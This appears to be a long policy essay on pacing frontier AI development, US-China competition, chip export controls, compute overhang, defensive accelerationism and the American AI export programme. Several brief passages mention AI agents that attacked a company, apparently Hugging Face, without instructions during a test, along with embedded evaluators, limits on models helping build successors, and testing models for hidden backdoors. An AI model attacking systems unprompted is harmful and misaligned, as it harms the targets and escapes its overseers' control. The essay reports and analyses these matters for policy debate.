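Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, and reports that Donald Trump refused to slow down and that Beijing saw the plan as a way to hold China back. The endorsements committed the companies to rather little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and nobody named a rate of progress that would be slow enough.

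In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to go with the plan. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had meanwhile slowed down a little on its own. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

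The speed limit works through a waiting period. Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to build future models for 14 days, although it may do safety research. Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days. Dividing the year by the wait gives the most rounds in which each new model could help build the next:

| Wait | Most rounds per year |
|---|---|
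| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

A frontier model takes weeks or months to train, so the 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic very little today. The longer waits would matter more if automated research shortened each round, which is the kind of acceleration they are meant to prevent. Older models could keep helping during the waits.

### Who decides when to spend the lead?

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. The extra time they gain is at most the length of the lead. For example, if America has a six-month lead and works at half speed while China works at full speed, the lead lasts for a year. America makes six months of progress in that year, so its researchers gain six extra months.

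In November Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants an extra year or two. Even a 12-month lead would cover only one year and leave nothing in reserve, so the rest has to come from tighter export controls, an agreement with China, or Chinese companies slowing down when American ones do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would slow down somewhat, because they learn so much from American models.

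A single company also cannot use the national lead over China to make time for safety work on its own. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but it could erase much or all of a company's lead over its American rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models in less than six weeks, between mid-October and 18 November. If one careful company waits while the others carry on, the frontier moves just as fast and the careful company has less influence over it.

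Anthropic's own rules reflect this problem. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the new version of its policy no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. There is a respectable reason for the change: if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. But Anthropic has dropped the promise for close races, where, according to its own *2028* paper, the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. It also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. The November delay is better evidence of good intentions than the policy, because Anthropic chose to delay in what Amodei describes as a close race.

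The blogger thezvi makes a more basic objection to the strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices because good recruits and customers expect them. He admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Thezvi, who considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, thinks the extra influence gained by leading doesn't justify speeding up the field. Amodei promises to stop if he ever decides that AI can't be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how he would know.

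The evaluators are meant to supply some of the missing discipline. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the AI company would invite the evaluators, give them their badges, and keep a narrow right to redact what they write. According to thezvi, companies have since given evaluators less than full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can still usefully tell the public when a company is breaking its word, but anyone who wants a lead to be used for caution needs an institution that can also stop the company.

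### Would the controls make China race harder?

Amodei asks America to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. The New Indian Express tests this against a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Under some conditions both players pause, under others both race, and under others they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Sometimes the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up, which is the case Amodei fears. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its chips doesn't have that effect.

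Anthropic has several replies to the charge that controls backfire. China launched its big programmes to make its own chips years before the controls existed. One analysis of the companies' plans projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese engineers do find ways to use fewer chips, but they need chips to run the experiments that lead to those methods. An opinion article in The Daily Wire still predicts that the controls will speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency in the long run.

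Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, its replies address only how fast China can develop AI. A government short of chips can still take more risks with the ones it has, by skipping tests or handing research over to AI sooner. Bauschard, like Katzke and Futerman, warns that a commanding American lead could provoke a Chinese attack. Chip controls could therefore add months to the American lead but make each month more dangerous, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

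Anthropic also says that talks with China about safety will go best if America is far ahead. The history of nuclear weapons gives this little support. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles. Amodei offers SALT as a model for limiting AI self-improvement, but a country that is far behind has a reason to reject a limit that would keep it behind. He could answer that a bigger lead gives America more to offer.

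### The interests of the people in front

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarks that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to make him delay the sale. Quartz had already described the January essay as partly a positioning statement.

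Regulation can protect incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that regulation aimed at laboratories with many lawyers would end up being written by those laboratories. If a law requires a certificate before a model can pass some threshold, companies already past it face less competition from those still below it.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. He opposes federal preemption of most stricter state laws and says that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, positions that a company seeking cover would be unlikely to take. The New Indian Express, although sceptical, notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which isn't how governments usually treat a company that has captured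 them.

His proposals deserve different degrees of suspicion. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing, so its opinion of them should count for less than the evidence. Delaying its own model costs Anthropic money, so it has little selfish reason to exaggerate the need for a delay. A speed limit on every company falls in between, since it would slow Anthropic's growth but also make Anthropic harder to overtake.

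### Unused chips

Another argument for speed is that a pause would make later progress more abrupt. Altman made this argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and improve slowly, partly because there would be fewer spare chips for it to use. With slow improvement, people could learn from the mistakes of each system before a slightly better one arrived. Forecasters use the term *compute overhang* for chips that could build up while developers were not using them for larger training runs.

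Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year, as Gan assumes for his single laboratory. Starting from 1, the largest run grows to 4 after one year and 16 after two. If governments forbid larger runs for two years but chip factories keep working, developers can go straight from 1 to 16 when the ban ends. Society then gets two years of progress in a single step, with no chance to study the size-4 system in between.

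Better software adds to the problem. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a specially built supercomputer. A LessWrong analysis from 2020 estimated that a modern chess program could play as well on a desktop computer from 1994. So a pause in training wouldn't stop people from finding better methods, which they could apply all at once when the pause ended.

But the world with the pause never has a more powerful system than the world without one. It stays at 1 for two years and then catches up. The pause is harmful only if the suddenness of the jump does more damage than two years of preparation prevent. Governments could also end a pause gradually, by letting training runs grow fourfold a year from where they stopped. (This would take some enforcing, because anyone who cheated could jump by a factor of 16.)

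A second objection is that rapid AI progress increases the supply of compute. Companies buy chips because AI products earn money and because investors expect the next model to be better, so they would probably buy fewer during a long pause. If the stock of chips only doubled each year, it would be four times as large after two years. A year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production and other infrastructure. Anyone worried about spare chips has a reason to limit chip production, which few accelerationists want to do.

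The events of 2026 give Altman's argument some support. If laboratories had stopped in 2023, Amodei's gold mine would not exist, and nobody would have seen 700 agents attack a company without instructions. But that attack happened in a test, not in a product. Developers can learn from a new system without selling it to millions of people, and selling it lets foreign rivals distil it. By September 2026 Altman himself supported pacing. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he argued that safety techniques need to stay ahead of what models can do.

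Spare chips would also complicate an agreement with China. If both countries paused but kept their data centres intact, each would have to trust the other not to restart first. America would be harder to trust because it has far more chips and could advance further after a restart. Export controls can create a similar potential for sudden progress in China, where engineers are learning to get more out of less computing power. If they got enough chips, through a policy change in Washington or a breakthrough at home, their models could improve very quickly.

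### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin's version of accelerationism depends less on who is ahead. In November 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with the essay *My techno-optimism*, which proposed "d/acc". The *d* stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that excessive caution does harm. But he thinks people should choose which technologies to speed up, because the market won't necessarily produce the protective ones first. Bostrom recommended something similar in 2002, which he called differential technological development.

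Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack people or to protect them. He also asks whether the protection depends on a powerful authority, which might itself become the threat. One of his historical examples is Switzerland, where mountains made the country hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves locally. He wants technology to give everyone something like mountains. His examples fall into four groups:

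| What needs protecting | From what | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | War and disaster | Local power generation; satellite internet that works when ground networks fail |
| Bodies | Pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, faster vaccines |
| Computers | Hacking | Encryption; software with a mathematical proof that certain bugs are absent |
| Public knowledge | Fraud and manipulation | Notes in which users correct misleading posts; prediction markets |

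AI fits badly into this scheme because it can help with every kind of attack and defence. Buterin thinks AI calls for unusual care. In January 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved insufficient, he suggested building in the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, a kind of safeguard that few other accelerationists have designed.

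One objection is that many defensive tools are also weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of the web browser Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have used those bugs to break in. Mythos was defensive mainly because the defenders got it first, which supports the argument for keeping a lead. Giving selected defenders early access also conflicts with Buterin's preference for decentralisation, since a company had to choose who would be protected.

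Defensive technology can still be threatening. A country with a perfect missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors would alarm China for the same reason. Buterin's test works best on technologies like air filters, which protect whoever is in the room and are useless for attack, and worst on AI models that find bugs, whose effect depends on who gets them and in what order.

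This distinction is useful for policy towards China. Better wastewater monitoring in China could catch an outbreak before it reached America. Fixing software that both countries use protects both. If Chinese developers had better methods for detecting deception in their models, Americans would be safer from Chinese mistakes. America doesn't lose its lead over China by sharing such things, as it might by sharing chips. Sharing them could even reduce the desire to race, because evidence of how AI systems go wrong would make a follower fear catastrophe more. Amodei's September essay mentions sharing data about incidents with Beijing, though The New Indian Express counts one sentence on that and three paragraphs on chips. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

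A government would not share everything. American spies also exploit flaws in foreign software, and they would have fewer to exploit if China's systems became more secure. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful both as a product and as a weapon. But a government can judge these cases one by one, and it can publish some things, such as the design of an air filter, without trusting China.

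### Pacing for accelerationists

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) states its claim in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The subtitle adapts a military saying that people who hurry lose more time correcting their mistakes than they gain by hurrying. On this view, someone who wants as much AI as possible over twenty years might accept less of it this year.

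Nuclear power is a reasonable precedent. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it turned many Americans against reactors and led to stricter rules that made new ones more expensive. Orders for new reactors had already fallen by then, so the accident doesn't explain all of the industry's decline. Andreessen attributes the thousand plants America never built to excessive caution, but some of that caution was a response to accidents. An AI accident much worse than the attack on Hugging Face could likewise turn the public against AI and lead to stricter rules, and a six-week delay is a small setback by comparison.

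Whether pacing is faster overall depends on how likely such an accident is, how much pacing reduces the chance, and how long the backlash would last. An accident in one country can also cause a backlash in another. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. An American accelerationist who wants uninterrupted progress therefore has a selfish reason to help Chinese laboratories avoid a disaster.

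## Winning the world market for American AI

Some American accelerationists want to beat China but don't expect anyone to build AGI soon. They see a contest with no end. In their view, the United States is winning as long as most of the world uses American chips, models and standards, and it has to keep winning customers, as carmakers do.

David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Jensen Huang have each argued for part of this position. Krishnan contributed the doubt about AGI, and Sacks contributed the definition of victory. Huang ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. His case for selling chips widely doesn't depend on any view about AGI. In 2025 he lobbied Trump to lift a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*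 (2025), a critical account of the administration's AI policy, he argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none.

### Why market share might matter

Technology gets cheaper as more people buy it. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with a billion has to recover only $1. Running the model costs extra for each customer. Chip companies also pay for each design only once, so the company that sells the most can charge less than its rivals and still make a profit.

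Customers may also find it expensive to leave. Engineers program Nvidia's chips with its own software, CUDA, and over nearly two decades they have written a great deal of code that assumes it. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest some of that code. It gains by switching only if

yearly saving × years of use > cost of switching

If switching from Nvidia to Huawei's cheaper chips costs $1 million and saves $300,000 a year, a company that replaces its chips every three years should stay with Nvidia.

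Finally, a company that earns more abroad can spend more on developing its next chip or model, which then attracts more customers. The same is true of Chinese companies, so every customer who goes to Huawei costs Nvidia revenue and gives Huawei money to catch up. This is why Sacks, as Transformer reports, would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

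### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the administration adopted much of this as official policy in The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. They wrote that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Their introduction compares the contest to the space race but mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The comparison is odd because the race to the Moon had a finish line and wasn't decided by market share.

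The first of the plan's three pillars, innovation, covers removing regulations that hold AI back (including by pressuring states with strict AI laws), funding science and helping businesses use AI. The White House says slow adoption by large organisations limits AI's benefits more than any shortage of good models does. It singles out health care as especially slow and wants a "try-first" culture, with places where companies can test AI tools under regulators' supervision. Someone racing to superintelligence would have little reason to focus on getting hospitals to use today's models.

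The second pillar is infrastructure, meaning data centres, chip factories and above all electricity. The White House says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The administration wants faster permits and more trained workers.

The plan's third pillar is diplomacy and security. The White House wants to sell the whole American AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", arguing that those that can't buy it will turn to America's rivals. It also wants to oppose Chinese influence in international standards bodies. But the same pillar describes denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security, and calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines, and tariffs on allies that supply what America withholds. So although the plan's idea of victory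 is the same as Sacks's, it doesn't recommend selling advanced chips to China.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States wanted to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". As Phenomenal World points out, this is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of stopping adversaries from using American innovations for their own ends.

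Open-weight models create a similar conflict. The White House encourages American developers to publish their weights because open models could become global standards, but it also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American research. A Chinese company can download an American open-weight model as easily as a Brazilian company can. An official could reasonably argue that wide use abroad is worth what China learns, but the plan doesn't discuss this trade-off.

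### The export programme

On the day the White House published the plan, Trump signed an order setting up a programme to sell American AI abroad. The Commerce Department requested comments in October 2025 and invited proposals from April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

The department wanted consortia of companies to offer complete packages. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the five layers each package needed: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally be American. Foreign companies could take part unless they were in China or under Chinese control. Each consortium had to name a target market and the foreign competitors there. It had a better chance if American help could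 sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel of the Commerce Department said this was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for so much commercial diplomacy. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, had warned when the plan came out that exports on this scale would need sustained commercial diplomacy.

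On 16 November 2026 the department chose its first 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, so some companies lead more than one. By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The new name is not very informative about the products. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package, in which the business software company Salesforce offers its cloud service, data management and AI agents.

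American diplomats will now show foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages. The consortia get introductions to foreign governments, faster decisions on export licences and priority when officials refer projects for federal loans. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without offering all five layers. The programme helps consortia sell, but each one still has to find a buyer. It will also be hard to tell which sales the programme caused. For example, Stan reports that Salesforce's technology supported government work in more than 30 countries before the department chose it.

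A much larger deal came from direct negotiation between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to allow the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 23 November 2026). It valued the chips at tens of billions of dollars and did not mention the export programme in its announcement. Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000 of the chips, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar.

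The department also restricted exports on the day it announced the 33 consortia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports a rule that limits chip sales to some foreign data centres and requires licences for five more countries, which UA.News names as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American officials feared that Chinese companies would get round the chip controls by renting computers there. That concern is serious, but the programme was meant to win markets like these, and a buyer in Brazil may prefer a supplier who doesn't need a US licence.

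### How doubt about AGI changes the chip question

Someone who wants the US to reach superintelligence first and someone who wants American AI to win the world market can disagree about whether the same event is good for America.

| Event | Race to superintelligence | Contest for the world market |
|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory gains two months on its Chinese rivals | Possibly decisive | Useful if customers notice the difference |
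| Thousands of foreign hospitals adopt last year's American model | Almost irrelevant | A large gain |
| A Chinese open-weight model, six months behind the best, becomes popular abroad | Reassuring, since China is behind | A serious loss |
| A Chinese company buys 10,000 American chips | Dangerous | Revenue, and a customer who might have gone to Huawei |

The last row shows how doubt about AGI can reverse the conclusion about selling to China. If superintelligence is near, each chip in China could help the Chinese government build it first. If it isn't, the chip is an ordinary product, and refusing to sell it means losing a customer to a competitor.

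But the doubt has to be very strong. Suppose that selling chips to China is worth 1 to America if AGI is far away, and costs America 20 if AGI is near. (Both numbers are invented.) Selling is then the better choice only if

chance that AGI is near × 20 < chance that it isn't × 1

If the harm is 20 times as large as the benefit, selling is worthwhile only when the chance that AGI is near is less than 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the harm were only as large as the benefit, any chance under 50 per cent would justify selling. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to be near, but puts the chance above 5 per cent, should still refuse to sell if they accept that losing the race would be a catastrophe on this scale.

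Krishnan sounded more than 95 per cent sure that AGI was far away, but nothing in 2025 or 2026 justified that much confidence. Amodei may be wrong about where AI that helps build its successors will lead, but a 5 per cent chance that he is right is enough to change the answer in this example.

Even someone certain that AGI is far away might not want to sell chips to China. Chips have military uses, which is one of the White House's reasons for withholding them. Chinese developers also compete with American ones for customers in other countries. Suppose that Nvidia sells a Chinese company a chip for $30,000, and the company uses it to take $100,000 of business in Mexico from an American AI company. Nvidia is better off, but American companies together have lost $70,000. Huang can answer that if Huawei would have supplied an equally good chip, America would have lost the $100,000 anyway, and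 the sale at least recovers $30,000. That answer depends on how many good chips Huawei can make. If Huawei's output is as small as Anthropic believes, most of the American chips sold would add to Chinese companies' supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

### Can AI keep its customers?

Microsoft's Windows dominated personal computers for decades partly because programs written for it wouldn't run on other systems. People bought Windows for the programs, and developers wrote programs for Windows because people had it. AI models are less protected from competitors. They take instructions in ordinary language, so a business can send the same question to a different model. Many AI companies accept requests in the same format, so an engineer may be able to switch by changing a few lines of code. If moving to a cheaper model costs $20,000 in testing and saves $300,000 a year, it pays for itself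 in less than a month.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, thinks customers will find it much harder to change AI suppliers. Phenomenal World quotes her warning of "powerful lock-in effects" once AI is part of infrastructure and defence. Replacing it is expensive, and the technology changes so fast that other suppliers struggle to offer a competitive alternative.

Both views can be right about different customers. A translation app can change models over a weekend, but an electricity company can't if it has trained its staff to use one supplier's model, completed security checks on it and connected it to its control systems. Lock-in is also stronger for chips than for models, because buyers have already paid for the chips and use software written for them. It could grow for models too if businesses come to rely on AI agents that have years of their records and access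 to many of their systems.

The argument for haste depends on strong lock-in, meaning that customers find it hard to switch suppliers. If switching is easy, America can win back next year the customers it loses this year, and a Chinese lead in sales would be no more permanent than an American one. If switching is hard, early sales matter a great deal, but foreign governments also have good reason to avoid American technology while they still can.

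When a seller says publicly that it wants to make customers dependent, their government may block the sales, as China's did. Lutnick's televised remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, for whom it recalled the opium that British merchants once forced on China. According to Phenomenal World, they quickly told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

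Most countries can't do the same, because they have no equivalent of Huawei. Europeans worry about becoming a "digital colony" and many governments talk of digital sovereignty, but Phenomenal World finds that dependence on foreign technology has been hard to reduce. China is an alternative supplier. It has brokered agreements to build data centres in Chile and Peru, and Huawei equipment runs telecommunications networks in several Latin American countries. Phenomenal World argues that the choice of supplier hardly matters, because poorer countries used to learn from foreign technology and build their own industries, as China did, whereas both powers now offer them only rented access to AI.

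### The pull of Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models reduce this dependence, although Phenomenal World argues that they don't change it. A country that has downloaded a model can adapt it to its own languages and keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. The country still needs chips, but no foreign developer can turn off the model or raise its price.

Chinese developers have concentrated on open models, while many American companies sell access to closed ones. In September 2026 MyJoyOnline reported that Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had become popular in China and abroad because they were free and close to the frontier. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told MyJoyOnline that America might lead at the frontier while China gained great economic and geopolitical leverage by making good AI "cheap, open and ubiquitous".

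This is evidence of a real challenge to the American stack, but popularity doesn't establish market share, and the report gives no figures for use. The use of open-weight models is hard to measure because a company can download a model once and run it many times on its own computers without telling anyone, or download several and never use them.

The result also depends on what one counts. Suppose that American and Chinese models each did half of the world's AI work, and that the American ones cost ten times as much. American companies would receive 91 per cent of the revenue. If all the models ran on Nvidia's chips, America would also have the whole hardware market. Sacks might call that a victory because the world would be running on American chips, but Lee could still say that China had gained influence over half of the world's AI. The revenue would continue to fund American research,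 but customers might not keep paying for American models once they learned that a model at a tenth of the price was good enough.

Free models also give China less leverage than paid ones would. Beijing can't threaten to withdraw a model that people already have. It can still influence users in other ways, such as through what a model refuses to discuss. The White House wants American officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and hidden backdoors. But a country worried about being cut off by a foreign power faces a greater risk from closed American models. American companies could address that concern by publishing better open-weight models, as the Action Plan encourages. They would then earn less from the models, which weakens the argument that market share pays for research.

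### Who profits from the policy

Several of the people who shaped the policy came from the industry that benefits. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, among others. Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

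Export promotion always helps exporters, so that benefit alone doesn't show that the policy is bad. Governments have long helped sell aircraft abroad for the sake of jobs at home. The bigger problem is that "the American AI stack" covers companies whose interests conflict. Nvidia profits when a Chinese developer buys its chips, even if that developer then takes customers from OpenAI. Anthropic, which sells models, wants those sales stopped. Each can present its own interest as America's, and measuring American market share won't settle the argument, because the measure has to include both chips and models.

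Huang predicted that Chinese developers would become dependent on American chips. The H20 was a poor test of that prediction because Beijing told developers to stop buying it. A better test would be whether they stay with American chips when they are free to choose.

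## Is China racing for the same prize?

Americans who argue for beating China usually assume that both countries want the same thing. Aschenbrenner thinks the prize is superintelligence, and Sacks thinks it is the world market. If the Chinese government isn't trying to build superintelligence, the United States has less need to rush towards it and would lose less by slowing down.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing one another to AGI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He therefore considers the story of an American race with China for global dominance to be still, in important respects, "a fiction".

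Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), says in MyJoyOnline's report that China "very much sees it as a race" and that its leaders regard AI as "a power maximiser". Her view is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's, although the two seem to conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that Beijing is trying to build AGI first, while Arcesati says that Beijing wants China to be the leading force in AI. A government can want to lead in AI without expecting AGI, as several of Trump's advisers do.

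Anthropic's *2028* paper is closer to Arcesati's view. Its warning doesn't depend on whether Beijing believes in AGI, because China's army and security services could use very capable models however they were developed. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence about China to religious dogma, by which it means firm opinions unsupported by facts.

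### Plans, chips and money

The AI+ Initiative, which China's State Council published in August 2025, is the country's most comprehensive plan for AI. Transformer finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The government mainly wants people to use AI, and aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The initiative resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme that promoted use of the internet. The most urgent purposes of AI+ are to boost the economy and help with the country's demographic problems.

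The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, comes a little closer to Silicon Valley's language by promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any particular approach. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official can use it for software that is useful in many industries. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and countries don't compete to be the only one with electricity. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

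A government racing in secret might publish much the same plans, however. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of a secret state race. A government with no interest in AGI would leave it out of such a plan nine times in ten, say, and a racing government six times in ten. Reading the plan should then lower the estimate only to 40 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

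What the government does with chips is better evidence, because a very large computing project is harder to hide than an ambition. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. To illustrate with invented probabilities, if a racing government had an 80 per cent chance of having visibly centralised compute by now, and a government that wasn't racing had none, the absence of such a move would lower the estimated probability that China is racing from 40 per cent to about 12 per cent.

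But this is evidence only about a race led by the state. Washington hasn't pooled its companies' chips either, yet American companies are trying to build AGI. China's companies could be trying too, and the heads of several of them say they are. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his goal was AGI and that the embargo on advanced chips, rather than a lack of money, was holding him back. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would only be a step towards superintelligence.

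Chinese AI companies spend much less than their American counterparts. Transformer points out that Zhipu AI, a well-known Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from private investors and its public share sale, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Zhipu is a start-up and larger Chinese companies spend far more. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud computing. Amadori and colleagues also cite the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment. Even so, American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, towards efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines.

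Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. In Silicon Valley, most of the money goes into making language models larger. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that this will work. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If many Chinese scientists share this view, China's investment in robots could be partly an investment in AGI, even though it looks like industrial policy. According to MyJoyOnline, China's factories have more than two million robots, and the country shipped over nine-tenths of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026.

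It is hard to tell whether China's strategy is a preference or a response to scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scale, but that China has strong industries that produce plenty of data. Spreading AI through the economy is therefore sensible for China, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence. If scarcity explains the strategy, they might change course once they had more chips, and Liang's complaint about the embargo suggests that at least one developer would.

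China's military spending on AI doesn't show whether it is racing to build AGI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 in the records of the Chinese army and state-owned defence companies. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, systems for analysing intelligence, and software that predicts when equipment will break down. None of these requires AGI, but the contracts predate ChatGPT, and the army would presumably buy different things today. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that the Chinese army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. This is a kind of race, but an army can compete in it with ordinary software.

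### What Beijing is afraid of

Chinese leaders have a strong reason to compete in AI even if they never think about superintelligence. Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* relays a Wall Street Journal report of a conviction in Beijing that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to halt China's return as a great power.

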